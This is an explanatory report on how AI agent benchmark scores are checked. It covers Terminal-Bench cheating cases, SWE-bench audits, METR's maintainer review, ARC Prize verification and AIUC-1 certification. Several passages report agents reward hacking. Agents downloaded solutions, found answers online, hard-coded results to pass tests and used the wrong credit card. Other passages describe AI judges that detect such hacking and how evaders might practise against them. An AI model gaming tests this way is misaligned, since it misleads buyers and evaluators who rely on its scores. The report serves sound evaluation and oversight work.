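Terminal-Bench cases from 2026 show that a rerun can expose some problems with a submission and miss others. OpenBlock, the company behind an agent called OB-1, changed the time limits in one submission and later stored encrypted solutions inside the agent. Rerunning OB-1 at the official time limits would have exposed the first problem but not the second, because the solutions came with the agent. OpenBlock apologised publicly for the hidden solutions, and Terminal-Bench removed the agent from the leaderboard.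 QuantFlow's agent, Pilot, included each task's tests in its setup files. QuantFlow called this an accident, and Terminal-Bench removed the entry but invited the company to resubmit. A third agent, ForgeCode, downloaded a solution from the internet into its own instructions in several trials. Terminal-Bench rescored those trials to zero, its penalty for reward hacking, and left the rest of the submission in place.

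Both kinds of misconduct are common enough to supply test material for automated judges. Harbor, a platform for running agent benchmarks, hosts 1,000 labelled trials from Terminal-Bench 2, most of them contributed by the research group that produced the 2026 survey *Finding Widespread Cheating on Popular Agent Benchmarks*. The set has 469 examples of cheating through the harness, 373 of task-level reward hacking, and 154 clean trials. These proportions don't show how common cheating is on the leaderboard, because the trials were collected to test judges and are not a random sample.

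The tester can also leak answers by accident. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* describes an audit of the group's own harness for GAIA, a test of general assistants. Agents had access to a directory containing the correct answers, file names that revealed which benchmark they were taking, and websites that hosted copies of the answers. The group closed all three routes, but anyone who reran an agent in the harness before then would have reproduced the leak.

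### Contaminated tasks and faulty tests

Closing loopholes in the test environment does not stop a model from using answers it learned in training. OpenAI cited this problem in February 2026 as a reason for no longer reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had created in 2024 by having engineers screen 1,699 older problems and keep 500. Its other reason was that many tests rejected correct work. Learned answers raise scores and faulty tests lower them, so their combined effect on a particular score is hard to know.

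OpenAI checked the tests for the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. OpenAI found serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4%). In about 49 of these, the tests required particular implementation details, in one case a function name that the task description never mentioned. In about 26, the tests checked for features that the description left out, and the rest had miscellaneous faults.

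The 59.4% is a share of only the problems that o3 found difficult, but it amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If nobody could pass them honestly, the highest honest score would be 83.6%. OpenAI describes them as extremely difficult or impossible, so some may be solvable, which would make the true ceiling somewhat higher. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible, worth 6.2 percentage points on the 500-task benchmark. On one of them, the model's written reasoning mentioned a parameter that a later version of the software introduced. The tests required that parameter, but the task description did not state that requirement explicitly.

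OpenAI then looked for memorised answers in three vendors' models. It gave GPT-5 the details of each task, including the original fix, and had it question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash over 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. GPT-5 could have revealed the answers in its questions, so OpenAI used a second model to check the strongest cases and then reviewed the published examples by hand. This is good evidence that all three models had seen some of the benchmark in training. It does not show how many points each model gained as a result, so a buyer cannot subtract the gain from the published score. A rerun would include the same gain, because the model would still have the memorised answers.

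### Passes that users would reject

Even an uncontaminated pass may be worth little if the test is less demanding than the user. In March 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined this by asking four open-source maintainers, who decide whether changes go into a project's code, to review agents' solutions to SWE-bench Verified tasks. The maintainers came from three of the benchmark's 12 projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest). They reviewed 296 patches on 95 tasks without being told whether a person or a model had written them. The patches came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 265 had passed the automated tests.

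Maintainers also reject good human work, so METR gave them 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years before, and they approved 68%. METR then expressed each agent's result as a share of that baseline, so an agent whose patches maintainers would merge 34% of the time would score 50%. On this scale, the automated score was on average 24.2 percentage points higher than the maintainers' score, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even after allowing for noise in their decisions.

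The reasons for rejection matter to a buyer. Some patches only broke the project's style rules or were too long, which a reviewer could fix quickly. Others failed to solve the reported problem or broke other code. Minor flaws probably do not explain most of the gap, because it was almost the same when METR counted a patch as successful if the maintainer considered it more than 80% of the way to being acceptable.

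The study has several limits, most of which METR acknowledges. The agents had one attempt and could not respond to comments, whereas human developers normally revise their work. All the agent patches came from one harness. The maintainers could not run the projects' usual automated checks, and they may have recognised some of the human patches. The human baseline of 68% is also imprecise. It is based on 47 patches, so it has a standard error of nearly 7 percentage points, which METR's error estimates leave out. On the other hand, METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents. Newer models may do better, and METR thinks better prompting would resolve many of the quality problems.

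METR's data seem to conflict with OpenAI's audit. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches for METR that had failed the automated tests, and found a wrongly rejected patch on only one of 27 tasks. OpenAI found faulty tests in most of the problems it audited. This is partly because OpenAI chose problems that a strong model kept failing. The two also used different standards, so a patch that works but is too untidy for a maintainer to merge would count as wrongly rejected for OpenAI but not for METR.

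### Averages that hide inconsistency

An agent that averages 80% may be consistent or erratic, and a rerun will not show which, because random failures average out to about the same score each time.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured the consistency of 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They ran every task five times, on 165 tasks from GAIA and 26 airline customer-service tasks from tau-bench. They had left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them. Their measure of outcome consistency over T tasks is

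$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[1 - 4p_t(1 - p_t)\right]$$

where $p_t$ is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded on task $t$. A task contributes 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. An agent with an 80% chance of success on every task would have a consistency of 0.36 in the long run. One that always solves the same 80% of tasks would have 1.

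The group's tracker lists two agents with almost the same accuracy, 50.3% and 49.9%, but consistency scores of 0.55 and 0.67. Neither a vendor's headline accuracy figure nor a rerun of the test would show that difference. The most accurate agent succeeded 80.0% of the time and had a consistency score of 0.85. An agent would score roughly the same if it had a 50% chance of success on 15% of tasks and got the same result every time on the rest. It would then solve about 72.5% of tasks every time, which is the more useful figure for a company that wants to leave the agent unsupervised.

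Rewording instructions also lowered agents' accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues had a model rewrite each instruction in the style of real users, with typos and abbreviations but the same meaning. In the tracker's results, agents kept between 76% and 96% of their original accuracy. Technical faults such as timeouts affected them much less.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability has improved only slightly in 24 months while accuracy has risen steadily. The evidence that agents are inconsistent is stronger than the evidence for this trend. Their overall reliability score combines consistency, robustness and how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. They acknowledge that such choices are subjective. An agent that nearly always fails also counts as consistent. The weakest agent on the tracker scored 16.7% on accuracy but 0.69 on reliability, and the best reliability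 score was 0.87, so the reliability scale leaves less room for improvement than accuracy does. The study also used only two benchmarks, with one harness for each.

One objection is that the problem will disappear as agents improve, since an agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept that this would be true of a perfect agent, but reply that current agents are far from always succeeding on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep introducing harder ones. The objection is stronger for a narrow product that already succeeds on nearly everything its customers ask.

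The consistency measure itself needed outside checking. In the preprint, the formula wrongly gave a score of zero to any task on which the five runs did not all agree, making agents look less consistent than they were. Princeton University credits four readers with reporting the mistake, and the final version corrects it.

### Do repairs solve the problem?

Benchmark maintainers often fix faults once somebody finds them, but a patched benchmark can still be hackable. Wang and colleagues had a coding agent patch the benchmarks that BenchJack had broken, and nearly all the original exploits stopped working. But when they ran BenchJack again on the patched versions, only four benchmarks had lost more than half of their hackable tasks. On SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, it found new exploits because the weakness was in their basic design. Three rounds of attack and repair brought the share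 of hackable tasks below 10% on the four better-designed benchmarks, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. A stronger attacker might still find exploits that BenchJack missed.

For a repair to work, testers also have to use the repaired copy of the benchmark. CAIS blocked agents from looking up existing fixes in its own version of SWE-bench Pro, but warned that its patches might be incomplete and that the official copies might remain unpatched. Two honest testers could therefore get different scores for the same agent on the same benchmark, depending on which copy they used.

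Replacing a benchmark has not solved the problem for long either. When OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI says the best scores on Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and it then audited Pro too. The Decoder reports that OpenAI found roughly 30% of the tasks broken. In one, the description asked for a single space, but the hidden test expected two. A model that scores 80.3% when 30% of tasks are broken must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, whether through lenient tests, lucky guesses, memory or looking up the answer. OpenAI did not recommend a replacement for Pro.

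Much less is known about how repairs affect rankings. The repairs in Terminal-Bench 2.1 hardly changed the order of the agents, but they mostly removed obstacles that affected every agent. Closing a loophole is more likely to change the order, because some models use loopholes far more than others, as o4-mini did in CAISI's logs. Terminal-Bench announced which entries it had removed or rescored but did not publish a comparison of the rankings before and after.

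### What a verifier must inspect besides the score

A verifier should start with the agent's trajectories, which need to include the model's reasoning. Bercovich and colleagues tested an AI judge on known hacks, with its threshold set to wrongly flag 5% of legitimate runs. It caught 82% of the hacks when it could read the agent's full reasoning, but only 44% when it could see just the actions and their results. A vendor that withholds the reasoning therefore makes the verifier's check considerably weaker. Even with the reasoning available, people need to review the runs the judge flags. If 4 of an agent's 400 passes were hacks, the judge would flag about 3 of them along with about 20 honest passes.

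The verifier also has to examine the test environment and everything submitted with the agent, including any stored files, the time limits and the websites the agent could reach. These details are easy to miss. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without, and discovered the difference only by reading transcripts that the others had posted. It now runs coding tests offline. In cybersecurity tests, it lets agents install software packages and visit a list of approved sites.

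Even when the trajectories are clean, the tasks may be unsound or the passing work may not be useful. To check, the verifier needs specialists to compare a sample of the tests with the task descriptions. It also needs people who would use the work to judge a sample of passing results, with human work mixed in as a baseline. A hidden test set is needed to check for memorised answers. The verifier should also ask for the result of every run on every task, not just the average.

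## How do benchmark owners and independent testers verify a score?

Benchmark owners verify scores mainly by running the model themselves or by letting the vendor run it and then inspecting the records. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that maintains the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, runs models itself on tasks it keeps hidden. Terminal-Bench's tasks are public, so anyone can run them and submit the results for review. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a research project hosted at Princeton University, reran nine existing benchmarks on its own testing system.

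| | ARC Prize Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Holistic Agent Leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the test | ARC Prize | The submitter | The researchers |
| Tasks | Hidden | Public | From nine existing benchmarks |
| Agent's harness | ARC Prize's own, or one that uses the vendor's features | The submitter's choice | The researchers' choice for each benchmark |
| Records open to outsiders | Test code, costs and some outputs | The submitted runs | All agent logs |

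### ARC Prize Verified

Companies were announcing ARC-AGI scores when they launched products or raised money, but ARC Prize found that the scores often came from different tasks and prompts. In response, it started its verification programme in November 2025.

ARC Prize first chooses which models to test. Its *Official Testing Policy* requires a commercial model to be available through a public API with gross revenue of more than $10 million a month. The reasoning is that a company with so many customers has to make its model useful in general, which discourages tuning it to one benchmark. This safeguard is weak on its own, because a large company also gains from a high score.

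ARC Prize then sets the model's reasoning levels and token limits in a configuration file and runs the test with open-source code. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the model receives a grid puzzle and returns an answer, without tools or a harness. Only ARC-AGI-3 tests agents, using small games whose rules the model has to work out by playing.

ARC Prize calls the hidden tasks it uses for commercial models "semi-private", because it has to send them to the vendor's servers to get answers. It therefore requires every vendor to agree not to store the prompts or the model's replies, a policy known as zero data retention. ARC Prize accepts that some tasks may leak anyway, and releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year.

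To detect memorisation, ARC Prize compares scores on the public and hidden tasks. For systems that outsiders submit, it allows a difference of up to 10 percentage points on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 on ARC-AGI-3. The 15-point limit can't detect memorisation in a weak system, because one that scored 14% on the public games and zero on the hidden ones would still be within it.

Hidden tasks also do not stop a vendor from training its model on similar puzzles. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026, up from the previous record of 7.8%. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor and only tied with two other models. Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, replied that this does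 not rule out a broader improvement in reasoning, and Ning agreed that there had been some.

ARC Prize runs each configuration once, so its scores include no estimate of the variation between runs. The policy limits each run to $10,000, but ARC Prize has not kept to that limit. Claude Opus 4.8 exceeded it on the 55 hidden games, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, and ARC Prize said it would set a maximum for each game. The runs it later published for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost between $17,332 and $49,791.

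Limited money and time also make the scores less uniform than they look. ARC Prize changed its standard prompt around the time it tested Opus 4.8, to invite models to carry notes from one move to the next. It did not retest the six models it had already run, because that would have cost about $40,000. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) discloses that there was so little time for testing before that model's release that ARC-AGI-3 was run at only one level of reasoning effort.

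ARC Prize publishes results within 30 days of a model's release or, if the model is already public, within 30 days of finishing the test. Sponsors cannot delay publication further, which prevents a vendor from hiding a bad score. A panel of three academics reviews the policy and the methods, but not every result. This makes it closer to a scientific advisory board, although ARC Prize described the panel's work as an audit when it launched the programme. Vendors may display the ARC Prize Verified badge only beside a verified score. If a vendor manipulates a result, ARC Prize can publicly withdraw the score and bar the vendor from future tests.

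### Terminal-Bench after the cheating cases

Terminal-Bench developed its procedure in response to specific incidents, starting in September 2025, when OpenBlock changed the time limits. According to Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025), OpenBlock gave its agent, OB-1, 30 minutes for every task, when most tasks allowed five. This lengthened the limit on 75 tasks and shortened it on three. Terminal-Bench removed the score and wrote a checklist for approving submissions. OpenBlock then reran the agent with the correct limits and came first again.

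The checklist did not stop OpenBlock from later hiding encrypted solutions inside its agent, OB-1. A competitor exposed this while OB-1 was at the top of the leaderboard. *How to Achieve #1 on Terminal Bench* (Monk Z, 2026) describes using a rival agent, Ante, to examine recent submissions, and unpacking OB-1's published software. Competitors have the skill and motive to do this kind of checking, but it works only if they can download the agent, which is impossible when the agent runs on its maker's servers.

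Terminal-Bench then tightened its rules. Submitters must now supply the trajectory of every passing trial, and an AI judge reads all of them for signs of reward hacking. Submitters can challenge the judge's findings, and Terminal-Bench promised to release the judge so they could check their own runs before submitting.

Harbor's *Submit to a leaderboard* describes the current process. The submitter runs every task at least five times and uploads the results. Automatic checks confirm that the tasks are the right version, that the results are complete, and that nobody has changed the time limits or hardware settings. These checks would have caught OpenBlock's first offence. The AI judge then reads the trajectories, and the maintainers review the submission before they publish it. The uploaded runs become public, and the submitter generally cannot edit or delete them.

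The process does not require anyone to rerun the agent. None of the listed checks would reveal a submitter who ran the whole test several times and uploaded only the best set of results. In 2025 Terminal-Bench said it intended to add an optional validation step for agents that others can run, but Harbor's guide does not include one.

Harbor's own test, *rewardhackbench*, reports few errors by the judge, GPT-5.4 mini running in Codex, on 995 labelled trials. The judge caught 466 of 467 cases of cheating through the harness and 366 of 370 cases in which the model being judged had exploited a task. It wrongly flagged 2 of the other 158 trials. At that rate, a submission with 356 passing trials (80% of 445) would get four or five false flags, so the right to challenge them matters.

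Real submissions will probably be harder to judge than the labelled trials, which illustrate known patterns of cheating. A dishonest submitter who can download the judge can practise evading it. The judge that Bercovich and colleagues tested on other hacks missed a much larger share.

Little public evidence shows how the new process has worked. The leaderboard for version 2.1 has entries from May to July 2026, each with a margin of error and the cost of the run. In July, GodelNumbering, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, credited the team with removing many dubious entries but still questioned the time limits in the official GPT-5.5 entry. One comment proves little, and neither Terminal-Bench's announcement nor Harbor's guide gives better evidence, such as how many trials the judge flagged and how many challenges succeeded.

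Harbor accepts submissions only for Terminal-Bench 2.1. For Terminal-Bench 4.0, the maintainers ran the leaderboard tests themselves, which largely prevents dishonest submissions. They also fixed 19 tasks and removed eight, two of them because solutions had become public. Terminal-Bench now numbers its versions according to how a change affects old scores. If the tasks or the agent's environment change, the first number goes up and everyone has to rerun the test. If the scoring rule changes, the second number goes up and the maintainers can regrade the stored runs. This should make it easier to notice when two scores come from different versions of the test.

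### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Academic researchers, by contrast, rerun tests to make results comparable across models. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) chose nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. Only two of those benchmarks already had results for four or more of the models in the same harness.

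The researchers used one harness for every benchmark, by which they mean the shared software that launches the agents, keeps them apart from the benchmark's own files and logs every call to the model. The software that turns the model into an agent still differed between benchmarks. They ran 21,730 trials for about $40,000, or less than $2 each on average, but costs varied widely. Running one model on ScienceAgentBench cost $13 on average, while the researchers skipped Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, because they expected it to cost about $20,000.

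Surprisingly, more reasoning effort did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. On Online Mind2Web, two combinations of model and harness differed by two percentage points in accuracy, but one cost $171 to run and the other $1,577. A buyer who saw only a vendor's accuracy figure would miss that difference in cost.

Kapoor and colleagues then had an AI tool called Docent read 1,634 trajectories from three of the benchmarks, and checked by hand a sample of what it flagged. That check measures false alarms but not the cases Docent missed. On AssistantBench, which sets web research tasks, agents found the benchmark's answers online in eight cases. On two science benchmarks, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests. Some agents in flight-booking tasks used the wrong credit card. Most benchmarks would give such an agent the same zero as one that stopped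 and asked for help, although using the wrong card could do a customer real harm.

Some failures were not the agent's fault. In roughly 40% of failed tasks on the three benchmarks, the agent had met an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file. By reading the logs, the researchers also found a mistake in their own test. An agent that came with tau-bench had real test questions among its worked examples. The researchers had already paid for the runs and had to discard the results.

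### Should every model use the same harness?

OpenAI challenged ARC Prize's common harness in July 2026, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to two features of that harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again at each move. It also deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters.

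OpenAI reran the public games with two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning, and the other, compaction, summarises old history instead of deleting it. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares OpenAI's 38.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol with Opus 5's 30.2%, but OpenAI's figure is for the public games, while ARC Prize measured Opus 5 on the hidden ones. In the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the hidden ones, so its score on the hidden games with the new settings might have been well below 38.3%.

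ARC Prize argues for a common harness because it gives every vendor the same conditions, and because a truly general intelligence should not need special help. Its co-founder, François Chollet, nevertheless accepted much of OpenAI's argument. He would still forbid a harness built for the benchmark, but would allow general settings that every API customer can use. He acknowledged that vendors would then be tested under different settings, and thought this acceptable if the settings and costs were clear.

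ARC Prize applied this approach to GPT-6 Astra in September. Its Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. Its Provider Adapter harness also uses the vendor's own features for retaining reasoning and compacting history. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores on the hidden games:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
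|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The harness mattered far more than the reasoning effort. Astra did better with the adapter at the lowest effort setting than with the Standard harness at the highest, and every adapter run cost less than its Standard counterpart.

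Publishing both scores works only if people who quote them say which harness produced each one. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says the outlet's own launch story compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement. ARC Prize's *Results* makes the same mistake easy because its summary table has a single column for ARC-AGI-3, with 99.95% for GPT-6 and 7.78% for GPT-5.6.

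Which harness is fairer depends on the claim. A company that plans to build its own agent and switch between models learns more from the common harness, while one that will use OpenAI's API with those settings turned on learns more from the adapter. Even a common harness can favor some models. Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude models did better in one browsing harness and OpenAI's models in another. The adapter's drawback for a verifier is that ARC Prize cannot read the reasoning it preserves.

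Chollet's rule also leaves some cases unclear. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source toolkit for building agents, reports that Opus 5 scored 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 in the Strands harness. The toolkit is a general product that anyone can use, but it is not one of the vendor's API settings. ARC Prize still lists Opus 5 at 30.16%.

Terminal-Bench ranks each combination of harness and model as a separate entry, which mostly avoids the dispute. This suits a buyer who wants a finished agent, but it makes it hard to isolate the model's contribution.

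### When the vendor keeps the test questions

ARC Prize's rule on zero data retention conflicted with Anthropic's terms in June 2026. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it began keeping all prompts and replies for 30 days, even for business customers who previously had zero retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt. A small group of approved staff can read stored conversations, for example after an automated system flags them, and Anthropic logs each access.

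ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on those terms. It said it would publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Its refusal seems reasonable because a leak would be irreversible and one exception would make it difficult to hold other vendors to the rule. One could object that storing prompts for a month is not the same as training on them, and that Anthropic had a serious security reason. The refusal also left buyers without a verified score at launch.

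Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 on 12 June and restored it on 1 July. *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This* (Lutkus, 2026) notes that the retention rule was still in force. Anthropic relaxed the rule two months later, when it released Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announces a system that will store the data on infrastructure the customer controls. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 and Fable 5 with zero retention. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* adds that Anthropic acknowledged in August that the original rule would be unpopular and could cost it business.

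ARC Prize now lists Fable 5 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2. Neither Fable 5 nor Fable 5.1 has a score on ARC-AGI-3, but Fable 5.2, released in November, has scores on all three benchmarks, including 97.7% on ARC-AGI-3. Anthropic's exception probably made the later tests possible, but ARC Prize's list does not include the date or terms of the Fable 5 test. The missing scores may also have another cause, because Claude Opus 5.5 has no ARC-AGI-3 score either.

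The episode exposes a weakness of using hidden test sets on closed models. The verifier can keep the questions secret only with the vendor's cooperation, so a vendor that changes its contract can block verification, even unintentionally.

### What the independent testers run themselves

Testers who run many benchmarks also had to decide how to handle prompts that Fable 5's safety filters stopped. They could count these as failures or pass them to the older Claude Opus 4.8.

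Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 for Anthropic before release, with the older Opus 4.8 as a fallback. Fable 5 ranked first on the firm's Intelligence Index, a composite of ten tests, with a score of 64.9, but Opus 4.8 answered in roughly 8% of the tasks. The score therefore reflects what a customer with the same fallback would get, not what Fable 5 can do alone.

Vals AI, which runs public benchmarks and its own private ones, published scores under both rules. On GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 scored 93.18% and ranked second with the fallback, but scored 55.56% and ranked 94th when Vals AI counted refusals as failures. Its score on Vals AI's overall index fell only slightly, from 75.14% to 74.92%, so a buyer who looked only at the index would not know that the model refused many science questions.

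Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, separates the tasks that Fable 5 completed alone from those that the filters interrupted. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone and 17.6% of the interrupted ones. Telling them apart required searching the logs, because Claude Code did not mention the switch in its answers.

Anthropic handled interrupted tasks in two ways in its own results for Fable 5.1. It counted them as zero on OSWorld 2.0, but let an Opus model finish them on most of the other benchmarks. Anthropic discloses this in a note, but the note is lost if a reader copies only the numbers.

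Epoch AI uses its own standard harness for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Epoch ran every model at maximum reasoning effort, and that Fable 5 scored 88% on the hardest tier. Some figures on Epoch's site, such as the CursorBench results, do not come from its own runs. Scale AI uses a common harness for SWE-bench Pro.

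Vendors also check their own test set-ups against outside leaderboards. Before publishing a score for Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of scientific research tasks, Anthropic reran the benchmark on two older models. It measured Opus 5 at 29.0% and Fable 5 at 24.7%, compared with 30.0% and 21.4% on the public leaderboard. Both differences are within Anthropic's stated standard error. This suggests that its set-up was sound, but Anthropic still measured the 52.6% score for Fable 5.1 itself.

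### Who is left untested

Small companies with closed products have almost no way to get an ARC Prize Verified score. A company below the $10 million revenue threshold can post a result on ARC Prize's Community Leaderboard, but ARC Prize does not normally verify those results. It may verify an exceptional entry if the full system is open source, runs within 12 hours and costs no more than $10,000. It will then reimburse up to $2,500 of the cost.

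Terminal-Bench is more open to such companies, since a submitter needs only a qualifying run. It lists costs of $134 to $2,059 per run for the top entries on version 2.1. But the company runs the test itself, and it cannot submit to the newer version 4.

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard tested well-known models in harnesses that mostly came from earlier research, not the agents that companies sell. Its customer-service results come from a simulated airline. They cannot confirm the resolution rate of a product such as Fin, because that rate depends on each customer's help pages and internal systems. None of the three procedures covers claims of this kind.

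Large vendors also restrict access to some products, so outsiders cannot test them. Anthropic did not release Claude Mythos 5 to the public, so independent testers could measure only Fable 5. For the next version, Anthropic reports Terminal-Bench 4.0 scores of 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 and 55.8% for Fable 5.1. An outside tester can rerun the benchmark on Fable 5.1 but needs Anthropic's permission to check the Mythos 5.1 score.

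## What do audit and certification firms check?

Audit and certification firms mostly check whether a vendor has safeguards against harm and whether those safeguards work. AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents, also requires tests of the agent itself. These tests look for failures such as false statements and unauthorised actions, but they don't measure how often the agent completes its work. Some vendors also hold SOC 2 reports, which cover information systems, and ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, which cover the management of AI. None of the three requires anyone to confirm a published benchmark score or success rate.

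### What AIUC-1 covers

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that also sells insurance for AI agents, launched the AIUC-1 standard in 2025 and updates it every quarter. The July 2026 version has 51 requirements in force, in six domains. They appear in AIUC's response to *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally.

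| Domain | Requirements | Typical subjects | Requirements for outside testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Leaks of personal data, mixing of customers' data | 0 |
| Security | 10 | Attacks on the agent, access rights | 1 |
| Safety | 12 | Harmful or off-topic answers | 3 |
| Reliability | 4 | False statements, unsafe use of tools | 2 |
| Accountability | 15 | Failure plans, approvals, logs | 0 |
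| Society | 2 | Use of the agent for cyberattacks or weapons | 0 |

Some requirements are optional, and others apply only to agents with particular abilities.

An audit firm and AIUC divide the work. The audit firm checks the vendor's controls, meaning its policies, procedures and technical safeguards. It collects evidence, which can include the agent's code, settings and logs, and writes a report. AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate after reviewing all the material. For the two society requirements, the main evidence is test results from the developer of the underlying model, so the certificate rests partly on another vendor's own figures.

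AIUC repeats its tests every quarter, but controls are audited once a year. If a vendor replaced the model inside its agent a week after the audit, the next tests would cover the new version within about three months, but the audit report would describe the old version for almost a year.

The audit firm also checks that the vendor keeps logs of the agent's actions. Logging the model's written reasoning is optional, and AIUC advises financial institutions not to rely on that reasoning because it may not match the steps the model took. Even reasoning that poorly explains what an agent did can still reveal cheating. Bercovich and colleagues found that an AI judge caught far more reward hacking when it could read the reasoning. A vendor could therefore meet AIUC-1's logging requirement and still lack the records that a benchmark verifier needs.

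### What the reliability requirements test

AIUC-1 uses "reliability" in a narrower sense than Rabanser and colleagues, who measured whether an agent gets the same result each time. Two of AIUC-1's four reliability requirements concern hallucinations, which are false statements a model makes up. The vendor must have safeguards against them, such as fact-checking tools or citations, and outside experts must test for them at least every three months.

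The other two requirements concern tool calls, the commands an agent sends to other software. The vendor must restrict these, for example with a list of approved functions and a cap on transactions. At least every three months, outside experts must test whether the agent takes unauthorised actions, accesses restricted information or makes decisions beyond its intended scope.

AIUC's example is an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund or uses the wrong payment tool. The assessor tests for this by trying to make the agent exceed its authority. The requirement does not mention mistakes an agent makes with the right tool and within its limits. For example, an agent allowed to refund up to $100 might refund $40 to a customer who is owed $60, which a buyer would count as a failure.

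| Property of the agent | Does AIUC-1 require outside tests? | Numerical pass mark in the requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Makes false statements | Yes, at least every 3 months | None |
| Makes unauthorised tool calls | Yes, at least every 3 months | None |
| Completes its tasks | No | None |
| Gets the same result on repeated runs | No | None |
| Matches its published benchmark score | No | None |

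The two reliability tests do not measure an agent's success rate. A customer-service agent that passed every enquiry to a human would resolve 0% of them, but it could still score perfectly on both tests because it would make no false statements or unauthorised tool calls.

The hallucination tests do, however, cover false answers, which a resolution rate can miss. Under Intercom's counting rules, a customer who believes a false answer and leaves counts as resolved. A buyer would learn more from both measures together than from either alone.

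The certificate is hard to interpret because the standard sets no pass mark. The standard requires vendors to appoint qualified testers, document the results and track any fixes. myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations*, a copy of an entry in AIUC's evidence catalogue, lists only a report of the test results as evidence for that requirement. As the requirement is worded, agents that made false statements in 1% and 5% of tests could both qualify. AIUC may well refuse a certificate when the results are bad, but the requirements do not specify how bad they would have to be.

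One threshold may not suit every agent, because an error rate that is tolerable in drafting advertisements could be dangerous in medical advice. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that a test report should record its acceptance criteria, and that the institution using the agent should decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The institution can make that decision only if it can see the criteria and the results.

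The standard mentions performance elsewhere, but none of these requirements would verify a published claim. One optional requirement covers a quality management system, for which the vendor might set performance targets. Another has the vendor define which changes to the agent need formal approval from the vendor's own staff, and gives a 10% change in evaluation results as an example. A security requirement lists performance metrics among the technical details that vendors should limit sharing publicly, because attackers could use them. It also suggests that vendors review marketing material about their AI's capabilities to avoid revealing too much, not to check that the claims are true.

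### UiPath's route from scope to certificate

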